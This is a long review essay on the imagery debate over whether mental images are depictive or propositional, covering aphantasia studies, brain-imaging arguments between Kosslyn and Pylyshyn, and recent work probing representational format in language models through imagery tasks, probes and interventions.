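People with aphantasia might have images without noticing them. *The blind mind* (Keogh and Pearson, 2018) tested this with binocular rivalry, where imagining a pattern normally makes people more likely to see it afterwards. Imagining a pattern had almost no such effect on 15 people with aphantasia. *Revisiting the blind mind* (Keogh and Pearson, 2024) confirmed the result with over fifty people.

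*Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* covers a smaller group of 14 participants with aphantasia. They saw the pattern they had tried to imagine on 52.6% of trials, compared with 61.3% for typical imagers and 50% expected by chance. Their score did not differ reliably from chance, but a study this small could have missed a weak effect. Typical imagers' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points. If those scores follow a normal curve, about a quarter of typical imagers would score below 52.6%. The test is therefore better at distinguishing the groups than at classifying individuals.

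Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, measured pupil size, which people cannot easily control. Participants looked at one or four triangles, either bright or dark, for five seconds. After eight seconds, which gave any afterimage time to fade, they imagined the triangles for five seconds while looking at a gray screen. The pupils of 42 people from the general population were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. The difference was larger on trials with more vivid images and in people with a stronger rivalry effect (a correlation of 0.62 for single triangles).

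The 18 participants with aphantasia showed no reliable difference, although their pupils reacted normally to the real triangles. Eleven of the 18 had a difference of zero or in the wrong direction, compared with 4 of the 42 others. They seem to have been trying, because their pupils were wider when they attempted to imagine four triangles instead of one, and pupils widen with mental effort. The researchers calculated that the data were about three times as likely if imagined brightness had no effect on this group as if it had one, which is only moderate evidence of no effect.

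These participants had just seen the triangles and presumably remembered whether they were bright. This knowledge was apparently not enough to make their pupils shrink, so tacit knowledge is a poor explanation of the response in other people. But the response does not reveal the format of whatever causes it, because either a proposition about brightness in the visual system or a bright patch in an inner array could be connected to the pupils.

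### Rotation and memory without reported images

Phillips describes a 2022 study in which Pounder and colleagues gave people with aphantasia a mental rotation task. These participants were as accurate as typical imagers, and their response times depended on the angle of rotation in the same way. Only those with the lowest possible vividness score were slower. People with aphantasia were also as good at working out how many moves it would take to rearrange colored balls, though they took somewhat longer on the harder problems.

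*Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025) cites a similar result by Liu and Bartolomeo. People had to imagine pairs of things and compare them, for example by deciding whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Those with aphantasia were just as accurate as typical imagers but slower at every kind of comparison except spatial ones.

Some evidence suggests that people with aphantasia use other strategies. In 2021, Keogh and colleagues asked people to remember the tilt of a striped patch. People with aphantasia did as well as others, but they were less likely to report trying to picture the patch. They also lacked the usual advantage for vertical and horizontal stripes. Phillips thinks they may have remembered a label such as "two o'clock". The missing advantage suggests that they used a different process, but it doesn't show which one. Remembering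 labels might also produce the advantage, because "vertical" and "horizontal" are familiar words.

In 2022, Knight and colleagues tried to prevent participants from putting the tilt of a patch into words by showing the patch for only a quarter of a second and then covering it with another pattern. Participants reported the tilt nine seconds later. On half of the trials, they also had to memorize a sequence of dots during the delay. People with aphantasia did as well as typical imagers. This makes a verbal strategy less likely, but it does not rule out a propositional format, because the visual system could record a tilt of 37° in a proposition without the person putting it into words.

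### Decoding images that people say they lack

Brain imaging studies have found information about remembered and imagined things in the early visual cortex of people with aphantasia. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, Weber and colleagues (2024) reconstructed remembered patterns from activity in this area. The reconstructions were as accurate for weak imagers, some of whom were completely aphantasic, as for strong imagers. The decodable information also closely matched how precisely people remembered the patterns. This suggests that the activity contributes to memory, though participants had seen the patterns shortly before.

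Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, studied people deliberately trying to imagine striped patches. They could use activity in V1 to tell what people were trying to imagine, equally well in those with and without aphantasia. But a decoder trained on activity from people looking at the patches could identify imagined patches only in typical imagers. In people with aphantasia, the activity was also on the same side of the brain as the imagined patch, whereas in normal vision it is on the opposite side.

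A decoder trained on perception can fail on attempted imagery even when a decoder trained on attempted imagery succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers measure two spots in V1. Seeing vertical stripes produces activity of 5 and 2, and seeing horizontal stripes produces 2 and 5. A decoder trained on this activity can learn to label the stripes vertical when the first spot is more active than the second. If trying to imagine vertical stripes produces 2 and 3, and trying to imagine horizontal stripes produces 1 and 4, this decoder will label both horizontal and be right half the time, which is no better than chance. A new decoder trained on the imagery attempts can still learn to distinguish them from the activity of the first spot.

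Cabbai and colleagues found a different pattern in *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* (2024). Blindfolded participants heard evocative sounds and either just listened or deliberately tried to imagine what the sounds suggested. In people with aphantasia, the researchers could decode the content of the sounds from V1 during passive listening, though participants reported no images, but decoding was at chance when they deliberately tried to imagine. In typical imagers, decoding was more accurate during deliberate imagery than during passive listening.

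This seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, who could decode deliberate attempts. The tasks may explain the difference, since a striped patch in a known position is much simpler than the scene a sound suggests. The result for passive listening is also uncertain. *Decoding sound content in early visual cortex of aphantasic individuals*, a conference abstract, reports that in 22 blindfolded people with aphantasia, researchers could decode sounds only from part of a later area, V3. Decoding from V1 and the neighboring area V2 was worse than in typical imagers and in people blind from birth. Because the visual cortex of people who have never seen anything carries information about sounds, finding such information in V1 is not enough to show that a person has an unconscious picture.

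### Propositions, hidden images or sketches

One explanation is that people with aphantasia have no images and solve the tasks with propositions. This fits their missing pupil responses and some of their reported strategies. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, a 2025 study that included people with aphantasia, reports a similar conclusion about a technique for reducing fear by imagining what is feared. But a thought without visual images is not necessarily propositional, since a person might still use a map-like record of where things are.

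The philosopher Bence Nanay proposed in *Unconscious mental imagery* (2021) that some people with aphantasia have images they are not conscious of. *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), UNSW's announcement of Chang and colleagues' study, describes the study's result in the same way. Unconscious images would explain why people who report no imagery can perform well, but they should also affect binocular rivalry and the pupils. Nanay suggests that deliberate imagery does not influence rivalry in people with aphantasia. Phillips considers this ad hoc because deliberate imagery influences rivalry in everyone else.

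Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) object in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that the activity Chang and colleagues found lacks the resemblance to perception typical of imagery. Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, develops this objection into a dilemma. If the supposed unconscious images differ from perception in content, it is hard to see how they could help people solve visual tasks, and if they differ in format, it is doubtful that they are images. Blomkvist does not think one study refutes the hypothesis, but its defenders now have the burden of explaining what makes the activity an image.

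A third possibility is that people with aphantasia have conscious images but do not recognize them as images. The philosopher Teng (September 2026) argued in the talk *Imagery without Pictures* that much ordinary imagery is "schematic", meaning that it does not feel like a fading version of seeing something. Teng compares it to seeing a cat partly hidden by a curtain and still being aware of a whole cat. Someone with only schematic imagery could be aware of how the parts of a shape are arranged and still truthfully deny seeing a picture.

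Phillips (2025), in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, similarly argues that spatial imagery can be too abstract to show up on the vividness questionnaire. People could fail the rivalry and pupil tests, which depend on color or brightness, but pass rotation tests, which depend on spatial layout. In 2018, Keogh and Pearson's participants rated their spatial imagery above average. Brain damage can also impair visual imagery while sparing spatial imagery. In 1988, Farah and colleagues described a patient who was normal at mental rotation and map scanning but very poor at remembering colors and the tails of animals.

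This explanation fits the overall pattern best, but it needs independent tests. Otherwise its defenders could attribute every success to spatial imagery and every failure to missing visual imagery. One difficult case for it is MX, a patient who lost his imagery later in life. When he had to remember positions in a grid, repeating the word "the" impaired his performance, but tapping a pattern did not. Most people show the reverse, so MX seems to have used words for a task that others do spatially.

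Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't settle the format. A schematic image could be a rough sketch in an inner array or a structural description like Hinton's, which has no color or brightness.

### Equal performance and mimicry

Anderson's proof concerned two theories of the same mind. Aphantasia may be a case in which two groups of people use different formats but behave alike. If typical imagers rotate a pattern in an array while people with aphantasia change a list of angles, both groups' response times could still increase linearly with the angle of rotation, and at the same rate. Researchers would then be unable to tell from accuracy and response times which group used which format.

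However, this is mimicry only if the two groups use different formats. If both rely on the same kind of spatial representation, as Phillips's account suggests, they perform alike because they do the task in the same way. The same is true if everyone uses propositions and typical imagers merely have additional experiences. The match is also imperfect, since some people with aphantasia are slower, which may reflect a different process, a different format or just more caution.

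Chang and colleagues' result does not show that the format differs in aphantasia. Blomkvist reports their suggestion that the representation may be "warped" or "shifted", and treats this as a difference in format. But a mirror-image copy of a map is still a map, because distances on it still stand for distances in the world, even though a decoder that had learned positions from the original would fail on the copy. The activity on the unexpected side of the brain could come from such a rearranged map or from something that isn't a map.

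MX may be an example of mimicry within one person, with two strategies producing similar response times. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues had him judge rotated letters while they recorded electrical activity from his scalp. With normal letters, he showed a parietal signal that usually accompanies mental rotation. With mirror-reversed letters, his response times followed a similar pattern but the signal was missing, and the researchers concluded that he had switched to another strategy. Phillips suggests instead that MX may have rotated both kinds of letters but started at more variable times with the reversed ones, which would blur the signal when the researchers averaged over trials.

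## Whether brain data settled the dispute

Kosslyn declared the imagery debate resolved in his 1994 book *Image and Brain: The Resolution of the Imagery Debate*. He argued that people form images in the mapped areas of visual cortex, which do the job that an array did in his computer program. Pylyshyn replied in 2002 and 2003 that brain data had brought nobody closer to a workable picture theory. In 2015, Kosslyn and Joel Pearson again declared the debate over.

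### How much the claim covers

Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, concluded that people can use depictive representations as well as propositional ones. A single convincing case would establish this. If people compare the lengths of memorized stripes on an inner map, then some mental representation is depictive, even if nobody uses such a map to imagine a castle on a hill. In the same year, Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues made the stronger claim that visual imagery is depictive, which a single case would not establish.

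Pylyshyn's position had also become weaker. Kosslyn and colleagues complained in 2003 that he no longer insisted on language-like symbols and had retreated to a "nihilistic hypothesis" with no testable predictions. But Pylyshyn had suggested a format the year before, a restricted kind of logic that the computer scientist Hector Levesque called a "vivid representation". It can represent five squares only by having an entry for each. It can't state that there are no red squares, only describe a scene without any. Drawings have the same limits, although a vivid representation has no spatial layout. Pylyshyn did not develop the idea into a theory of imagery, and Kosslyn's side urged him to do so.

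### Does anything use the layout?

Pylyshyn did not deny that imagery involves the visual system, but he argued that this doesn't reveal the format of images. A brain area laid out like a map of the visual field can be active even if that layout plays no part in representing the image. Similarly, a JPEG file represents a photograph, but the arrangement of its data in the computer generally doesn't mirror the arrangement of the picture.

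Pylyshyn applied this to Kosslyn's 1995 finding that larger images produce activity further forward in V1. Kosslyn had said that people find parts faster on larger images because details are easier to make out on a larger display. Pylyshyn argued that this explanation requires a larger image to cover a larger area of cortex, whereas the study had shown only that it activates a different area.

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis answered that the way later visual areas process the activity matters, not the size of the active area in centimeters. The map enlarges the center of the visual field, so a centimeter of cortex further forward represents more of the scene than a centimeter at the back.

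This answers the objection, but it also means that cortical distance alone can't explain scanning times. By Horton and Hoyt's estimate, the first degree out from the center of gaze takes up

17.3 ln(1 + 1/0.75) ≈ 14.7 mm

of cortex, while the degree between 8° and 9° takes up

17.3 [ln(1 + 9/0.75) − ln(1 + 8/0.75)] ≈ 1.9 mm

If attention crossed the cortex at a steady speed, it would take almost eight times as long to cross the first of these degrees as the second. But scanning times increase linearly with distance. Kosslyn's theory can account for this if the process that reads the image corrects for the enlargement, or if the image shifts to keep the part in focus at the center. In both cases, the linear increase would depend on how the image is processed as much as on the cortical surface.

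Kosslyn and his colleagues had better evidence that the layout matters in ordinary vision. Damage to neighboring spots in visual cortex causes blind spots in neighboring parts of the visual field, and magnetic pulses to neighboring spots make people see flashes in neighboring places. For imagery, they cited an fMRI study by Klein and colleagues in which people pictured a checkered bow tie. Activity in V1 fell along the part of the map that represents the vertical midline of the visual field when people imagined the bow tie vertically, and along the part for the horizontal midline when they imagined it horizontally. Seeing the bow tie gave almost the same result.

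The study shows that imagined orientation affects where V1 is active, but not that any later process uses the distances on the map. A list of locations sorted by position would also produce activity in different places for the two bow ties.

Kosslyn's side also argued by reductio that if early visual cortex contains propositions, one could say the same of the retina. And if the retina depicts the scene, they saw no reason why the cortex, which is also laid out as a map, would discard the depiction. Pylyshyn did not dispute that the retina depicts the scene. He thought that vision exists to interpret patterns like the one on the retina, not to turn them into other patterns, and that people can think about what they see only after that interpretation. On this view, the two sides disagree about whether imagining something recreates a stage of vision that comes before interpretation.

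### A flat map that moves with the eyes

The map in V1 is two-dimensional, and what it represents changes with every eye movement, several times a second, but imagined scenes have depth and stay where they are. Scanning an image in depth gives much the same results as scanning across a flat picture, and people rotate the cube figures as easily in depth as in the plane. The neuroscientist Ingle raised the problem of eye movements in *Problems with a "cortical screen" for visual imagery* (2003). He added that the brain processes what things are and where they are along separate pathways, which come together only well beyond the mapped areas.

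Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis replied that an image doesn't need a stable panorama, because it depicts only a small part of the world at a time. In 2003 they added that the mapped areas belong to a larger system, in which the parietal lobe represents spatial relations, including depth. The anatomy is plausible, but Pylyshyn pointed out that scanning an image gives the same results with and without depth. If the parietal lobe explains scanning in depth, it could also explain scanning without depth, and V1 would no longer be needed to explain the experiments that made Kosslyn's theory famous. Kosslyn's side could accept this and still defend depiction, because parts of the parietal lobe also contain maps.

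Pylyshyn also asked why images lack some of the properties of patterns that really are on the retina. After looking at a bright shape, people see an afterimage, which appears larger against a more distant wall. If it covers an angle θ, its apparent width on a wall at distance d is roughly

s = 2d tan(θ/2)

so an afterimage 5° wide looks about 9 centimeters wide at one meter and 17 centimeters wide at two. A mental image projected onto the wall doesn't grow in this way.

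Kosslyn's side replied that such effects depend on input from the eyes, whereas mental images come from memory. Pylyshyn thought this too convenient, because Kosslyn counted it as a success when imagery did share a low-level effect with vision, such as people's poorer resolution of diagonal stripes than of vertical or horizontal ones. A theory's proponents could avoid this objection by stating in advance the stage at which each effect arises. Kosslyn's side did name the stage for color mixing, which begins at the retina.

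Pylyshyn proposed that the space in imagery is the real space around the person. Someone who pictures the island map might think of the hut as where the lamp is and the well as at the edge of the desk, then shift attention between the two. This would explain why imagined places stay in place when the eyes move. It also fits reports that patients with neglect omit different things from an imagined scene when they turn their heads. Kosslyn and his colleagues objected that scanning works just as well with closed eyes, but people remember for a while where nearby things are after closing their eyes. The decoding studies are a bigger problem for this proposal, because linking parts of a painting to places in a room would not obviously make early visual cortex respond to the painting's orientations and fine detail.

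### Activity without a causal role

Even if V1 held a perfect copy of an imagined object, the copy might be a by-product. Kosslyn's main evidence against this was the 1999 experiment in which magnetic pulses to the back of the head made people worse at comparing imagined stripes. Pylyshyn objected that the experiment had no control task of similar difficulty that didn't need imagery, so the pulses might have impaired more than imagery.

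Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis cited two other results. In a 1996 study, the amount of activity in V1 predicted how quickly people answered questions about their images, even after the researchers statistically controlled for other brain areas. In 2002, Sparing and colleagues found that magnetic pulses over visual cortex made people see more flashes just after they had imagined something visual, but not after an auditory task. Together with the 1999 experiment, these results make it hard to dismiss the activity as a by-product. But they don't show what format the images have because, as Pylyshyn noted, an area can contribute to a task without its layout contributing.

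In 1968, Marg and colleagues recorded single neurons in human visual cortex and found no effect of imagery. The psychologist Glenn Meyer described this little-known experiment in a commentary on Pylyshyn's 2002 article. Patients heard a neuron firing over a loudspeaker when a target appeared in the place that made it fire. The researchers then removed the target, and no patient could reproduce the sound by imagining the target in the same place. But the researchers tested only five neurons, one of them in V1, and had to trust that the patients were imagining the target.

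People who are blind from damage to V1 but still report vivid images seem to be the clearest counterexample to Kosslyn's theory. He and his colleagues answered that people experience an image when visual memories become active in the temporal lobe, and that early visual cortex is needed to reorganize the pattern. If so, these patients should be able to picture a six-pointed star but not find the parallelograms in it. Nobody had tested this when they suggested it. The prediction is a good one because it could easily turn out wrong, but sighted people also find such tasks hard, so the comparison group would need figures that it can reorganize. Pylyshyn questioned why the layout of V1 should explain what happens when people scan an image if the image they experience is in the temporal lobe.

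As late as 2017, Brogaard and Gatzia drew almost the opposite conclusion from the brain data in *Unconscious Imagination and the Mental Imagery Debate*. They emphasize that brain damage can remove imagery and leave perception intact, or the reverse, and conclude that conscious imagery may not share a mechanism with the kind of vision that recognizes objects. But they find overlap between unconscious imagery, as in imagined rotation, and the kind of vision that guides movement.

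### Feature codes

Fleming and Dijkstra note that some researchers had taken brain scans as resolving the debate. Wadia and colleagues' recordings of single neurons are stronger evidence than those scans that imagery and vision share a code. Fleming and Dijkstra describe the debate as a choice between a perception-like, "iconic" format and a language-like, propositional one. The new evidence favors the iconic side under that description, but a code can be shared with perception without being depictive.

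The code these neurons use does not fit the definition of a depictive representation. It describes an object by its values on 50 features, none of which stands for a part such as a handle. Removing one of the values would make the whole object less specific, not remove a piece of it. There are distances in this code, but they are distances between objects. With two invented features, suppose a teacup has the values (3, 1), a pot (3, 2) and a palm tree (−4, 5). The teacup is then 1 unit from the pot and

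√[(3 + 4)² + (1 − 5)²] ≈ 8.1

units from the palm tree. This can explain why the researchers' reconstructions sometimes confused a teacup with a pot. It says nothing about how far the teacup's handle is from its rim.

Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman had described this kind of correspondence in 1970 and called it second-order isomorphism. Similar objects have similar representations, but no representation has to resemble its object. In 2002, two commentators suggested to Pylyshyn that second-order isomorphism might offer a way to defend the idea of depiction. He replied that it is compatible with any format, since people could also judge similarity by inferring it from descriptions.

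The code is not a good example of a proposition either. It fails Kosslyn's criteria, since the 50 values don't divide into relations and arguments, and no combination of them is ungrammatical. Translating the values into 50 statements, such as "the value on feature 7 is 2.8", wouldn't make the code propositional, because a thermometer reading can be translated into a statement in the same way.

Both sides can accommodate the result. In Kosslyn's theory, the temporal lobe stores visual memories in a form that is not a map, and signals from there produce the depictive pattern in earlier visual areas. The recordings therefore support his account of where an image starts, but not the disputed claim that a depictive pattern follows. Pylyshyn had allowed that seeing and imagining might share a specifically visual vocabulary of symbols. Features like these could be part of that vocabulary, but they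 are graded, and he admitted that discrete symbols do not handle graded quantities very well.

Engineers have also built systems that use formats beyond the original two. The model in *Imagery in the entropic associative memory* takes in images, converts them into mathematical functions, and stores these as overlapping distributed representations. The system never manipulates the images themselves. The stored representations have some of the properties that made mental pictures attractive, but they are neither pictures nor sentences in an inner language.

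### What broke the deadlock

The most obvious explanation for the argument's revival is that researchers obtained the kind of physiological data that John Anderson had exempted from his proof. Kosslyn's change of mind supports this. In 1979 he and his colleagues called the proof uninteresting, but in 2002 they cited it to explain why they had turned to the brain, and conceded that scanning times alone do not require a depictive representation. Pylyshyn was not persuaded, and called it "sheer prejudice" to expect the answer only from neuroscience. The record since then partly supports him, because the brain data have not produced agreement and nobody has found a map in the brain whose distances have been shown to produce the scanning times.

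Brain data may have mattered more by limiting which processes theorists could propose. Once Kosslyn tied his theory to the wiring of V1, it made predictions about magnetic pulses and brain damage that the computer program could not make. Pylyshyn's behavioral experiments on scanning also restricted the theory. After those experiments, Kosslyn's side said in 2003 that no depictive theorist had ever claimed that people always scan their images. These constraints narrowed both positions, but more than one theory remains acceptable.

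A third possibility is that the two sides stopped insisting on a single format. Anderson and Herbert Simon had both expected the mind to use several formats, and Pearson and Kosslyn propose that researchers now describe all of them. Even Pylyshyn accepted that people might represent some magnitudes in an analog form, with one physical quantity standing for another. Accepting several formats explains why the argument became less heated, but not why people became convinced that one of them is depictive, which Pylyshyn never accepted.

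Many researchers also became interested in other questions. Interest in imagery had faded by the mid-1980s, before there were any brain scans to settle the dispute. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* places the format debate in the second phase of experiments on imagery. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, psychologists now define imagery as perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger. This definition leaves the format open, so they can study how vivid images are, or why some people report none, without choosing between Kosslyn and Pylyshyn.

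The best explanation of why most of the arguing stopped is that researchers changed the subject, which doesn't answer the old question. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry notes that much research on imagery still rests on the assumption, often unstated, that images must be inner pictures.

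## Inferring representational format in AI systems

Researchers have begun to give imagery tasks to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Researchers can record and change a network's internal states at will, which they cannot do with a brain, so they can test how much that access helps to identify the format of a representation.

### An imagery test for language models

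McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models the kind of task in which people combine a D and a J into an umbrella. They adapted 12 existing items and wrote 48 new ones, whose answers the models were unlikely to have seen in training. One hundred people each listened to 15 of the items and named the objects they imagined. Many items had several reasonable answers (three touching circles above a "v" could be balloons, a bouquet or ice cream), so another 376 people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted a drawing of the final shape. McCarty and Morales also rated the answers, and their ratings made up half of the score.

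People scored 2.85 on average, compared with 3.65 for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.35 for GPT-5 and 3.31 for o3-Pro. McCarty and Morales also count o3 (3.13) as better than people, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above their corrected threshold of 0.0028. Models did better when they wrote out more reasoning. For example, GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.35 at its highest. When o3 had to generate an image at each step, its score fell to 2.77.

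McCarty and Morales considered three explanations for how the models solved the task: purely propositional imagery, propositional imagery that draws on what a model learned from pictures, and pictorial imagery. They concluded that the models seem to have solved it by manipulating language, which challenges the view that the task requires a pictorial format.

The scores don't support a conclusion about format, because Anderson's proof applies to language models as well as to people. A model that assembled the letters in an inner array could give the same answers as one that rewrote descriptions of them. The verbal instructions don't reveal the format either, since people blind from birth can use a spoken description to build a representation that preserves distances. A model would be a counterexample to the pictorial view only if it solved the task without using pictures, and the experiment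 establishes only that it solved the task.

The best models can also process images, so they presumably learned from images as well as text. Qwen 3, which handles only text, had the lowest score (1.58), and a version that also handles images did not do significantly better (1.99). The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning from text alone is enough.

The drop in o3's score is weak evidence against reasoning with pictures, because the image generator may have drawn the steps incorrectly. *WM-VLM* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to generate intermediate visual states and reason with them. On mental rotation tasks, the model scored up to 39.25 percentage points higher than the same base model with ordinary fine-tuning.

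In a follow-up, *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, McCarty and Morales (2026) report that people and models made radically different mistakes on a large proportion of the items. This suggests that people and models use different representation–process pairs, but it doesn't show whether the difference is in the representation or the process.

Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, asked GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, to decide which of three block figures could not be a rotated version of a fourth. It was right 50% of the time, compared with about 79% for people. The researchers then connected it to a program that stored the figures in three dimensions, rotated them on command and returned pictures. This raised its accuracy to at most 62.5%, but when the model could also reset the figures to a standard view,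 it reached 97.5%. The model could compare pictures that were already lined up, but it didn't use rotation to line them up.

Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a depictive representation is of little use without suitable processes to operate on it. Hayashi and Hirata call the deficit "functional aphantasia". They intend the term only as a metaphor, but it is a poor one because people with aphantasia rotate figures about as accurately as anyone else.

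### Probes, interventions and a board game

A network's internal state consists of numbers called activations, which it computes in a series of layers. Researchers can record every activation and train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from them. They can also change the activations and let the network continue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two such interventions. Ablation removes a component to test whether a behavior depends on it. An interchange intervention copies a component's activations from one run into another to test whether they are enough to produce the behavior.

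The best-known example of these methods involves the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without receiving a picture of the board. A probe could still read the position of the discs from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different position, the network's predicted moves changed.

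The successful probe was non-linear. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations, did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the probes' training labels. The labels marked each disc as black or white, but the network recorded whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m and t are equal. If the network encodes m and t, a linear probe for black discs needs weights a and b and a constant c that make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases of a black disc require

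a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

and adding these gives c > 0. The two cases of a white disc require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

which gives c < 0, so no such probe exists. Yet a linear probe can read m directly. The code had looked complicated because the researchers were asking for the wrong variable.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes later work, which found that the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Even a network with a single layer develops such a record. But the record could be 64 separate entries, each recording who owns a square, rather than a picture of the board. The interventions show that the network uses this information, but not that it uses the distances between squares.

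Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) later looked for spatial information in general-purpose models. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, they had eight models trained only on text and code write programs that draw small pictures. Before a model began drawing, probes found a rough plan of the layout, but it contained only what the prompt implied. The model then kept track of the geometry as it drew. All eight models scored higher when they could draw in a common graphics format instead of the researchers' own commands. A bad drawing can therefore result from how a model has to express a layout.

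Other evidence suggests that such spatial information is patchy. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), linear probes explained at most 37–40% of the variation in the spatial variables, and little of this information was shared across tasks. Copying activations between runs changed the models' answers, so the models were using some of this information.

In AI models, as in the brain, information that a probe can read may have no effect on the answer. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) describes a model that was given an image of text and had to predict how the text would read after a rotation. Its internal state moved partway toward the state produced by an image of the rotated text, but the model still tended to answer with the original text.

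### Links or coordinates

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) used interventions to distinguish between two ways of storing relations. They gave 11 models pairs of statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked how Alice and Carol were related. A model could store the two links and combine them only when it gets the question, or it could give each person a location in a coordinate system as it reads. If each generation is one step down, Alice is at 0, Beth at −1 and Carol at −2. Both methods lead to the answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, so the answer alone doesn't reveal which one the model used.

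The researchers then recorded the models' activations for "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which puts Beth at 1 and Carol at 0. They copied the activations for the second statement into the original run. That statement is the same in both cases, so a model that stores links should still answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. A model that stores coordinates should now place Carol in Alice's own generation. The models mostly answered as if they had stored links, but in some conditions, especially with family trees, their answers shifted towards the coordinate prediction.

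In another experiment, Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a different family. The models then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. They seem to represent the family structure separately from the names that fill it, much as a proposition separates a relation from its arguments. The researchers compare this organization to a classical symbol-processing system.

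This is better evidence for a propositional format than any score on an imagery task, but the experiment with Carol tests when a model combines relations more than how it stores each one. A model that stored each link as a displacement of one generation, and added the displacements when asked, would give the same results. The tasks also involved relations such as kinship and age, so the models may represent shapes differently.

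In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) built a format into a model instead of trying to infer one. They added a workspace that records each object's position, rotation and size in five numbers and its shape in 32 more. Before the model answers a question, a mask hides all the earlier text, so the answer has to come from the workspace. Even with the format known in advance, it is hard to say whether the workspace is depictive. Its coordinates preserve the distances between objects, but they also form a list of locations, and the 32 shape numbers need not correspond to parts of the object.

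### Many explanations for one network

Full access to a network does not guarantee a unique explanation of what it does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

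Méloux and colleagues found many parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and several valid interpretations of each part. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one location. They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or control what a network does. Anderson had taken a similar view of models of imagery.

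Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers look for a map φ that translates its activations into the algorithm's variables. They translate the activations h, replace the value of one variable, and translate back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(replace(φ(h)))

An algorithm counts as a correct description of a network if intervening on the network's internal states always changes its output as the algorithm predicts. The test relies on a map, φ, between those states and the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be made to fit any network that solves the task by some choice of φ.

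The procedure has the same structure as Anderson's f T f⁻¹, and both proofs depend on distinctions being preserved. Anderson required each format to preserve the distinctions made in the other, and Sutter and colleagues assume that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. A complicated enough map can then relabel those activations to fit the algorithm.

However, in Anderson's proof the mind performs the translation, so the translation has to be fast enough to match people's response times. In the newer proof, φ is part of the researchers' analysis and the network never computes it. Limits on the network's speed therefore can't rule φ out, and a good fit may reflect the power of φ instead of anything the network does.

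Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with a sentence-completion task. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to supply "Juana" as the recipient. With a complicated map φ, an algorithm for this task fitted untrained language models perfectly, even though they couldn't do the task. But the map failed when tested on names it had not been fitted to. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only for a fully trained model.

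A convincing test should therefore limit the map's flexibility and try it on new cases. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) fitted a rotation between the internal representations of a text-only model and a model that also handles images, using 11% of the words the models share. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it has little freedom to create a match that isn't there. They then took the text model's difference between "elephant" and "dog", which they had not used for fitting, and rotated it into the other model. Adding it while that model processed a photo of a dog changed the model's answer to "elephant".

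This is good evidence that the two models relate words to each other in similar ways. But the similarity is a second-order isomorphism, like the one Shepard and Chipman described, so it doesn't show that either model represents the parts of an elephant in a spatial layout.

Limits on φ play the same role as the unwritten "ground rules" that Anderson noticed in psychology. Sutter and colleagues admit they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps, even though their results make them look attractive. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about networks, argues that researchers should at least state such assumptions. That would help readers see how much of a conclusion about format comes from the data.

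### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that produce effectively the same output in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so running it on every pixel draws a picture, here a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other to copy the first network's picture, using the standard method of adjusting connection weights to reduce errors. The picture already includes a network's output for every pixel, so testing more pixels would not tell the two apart.

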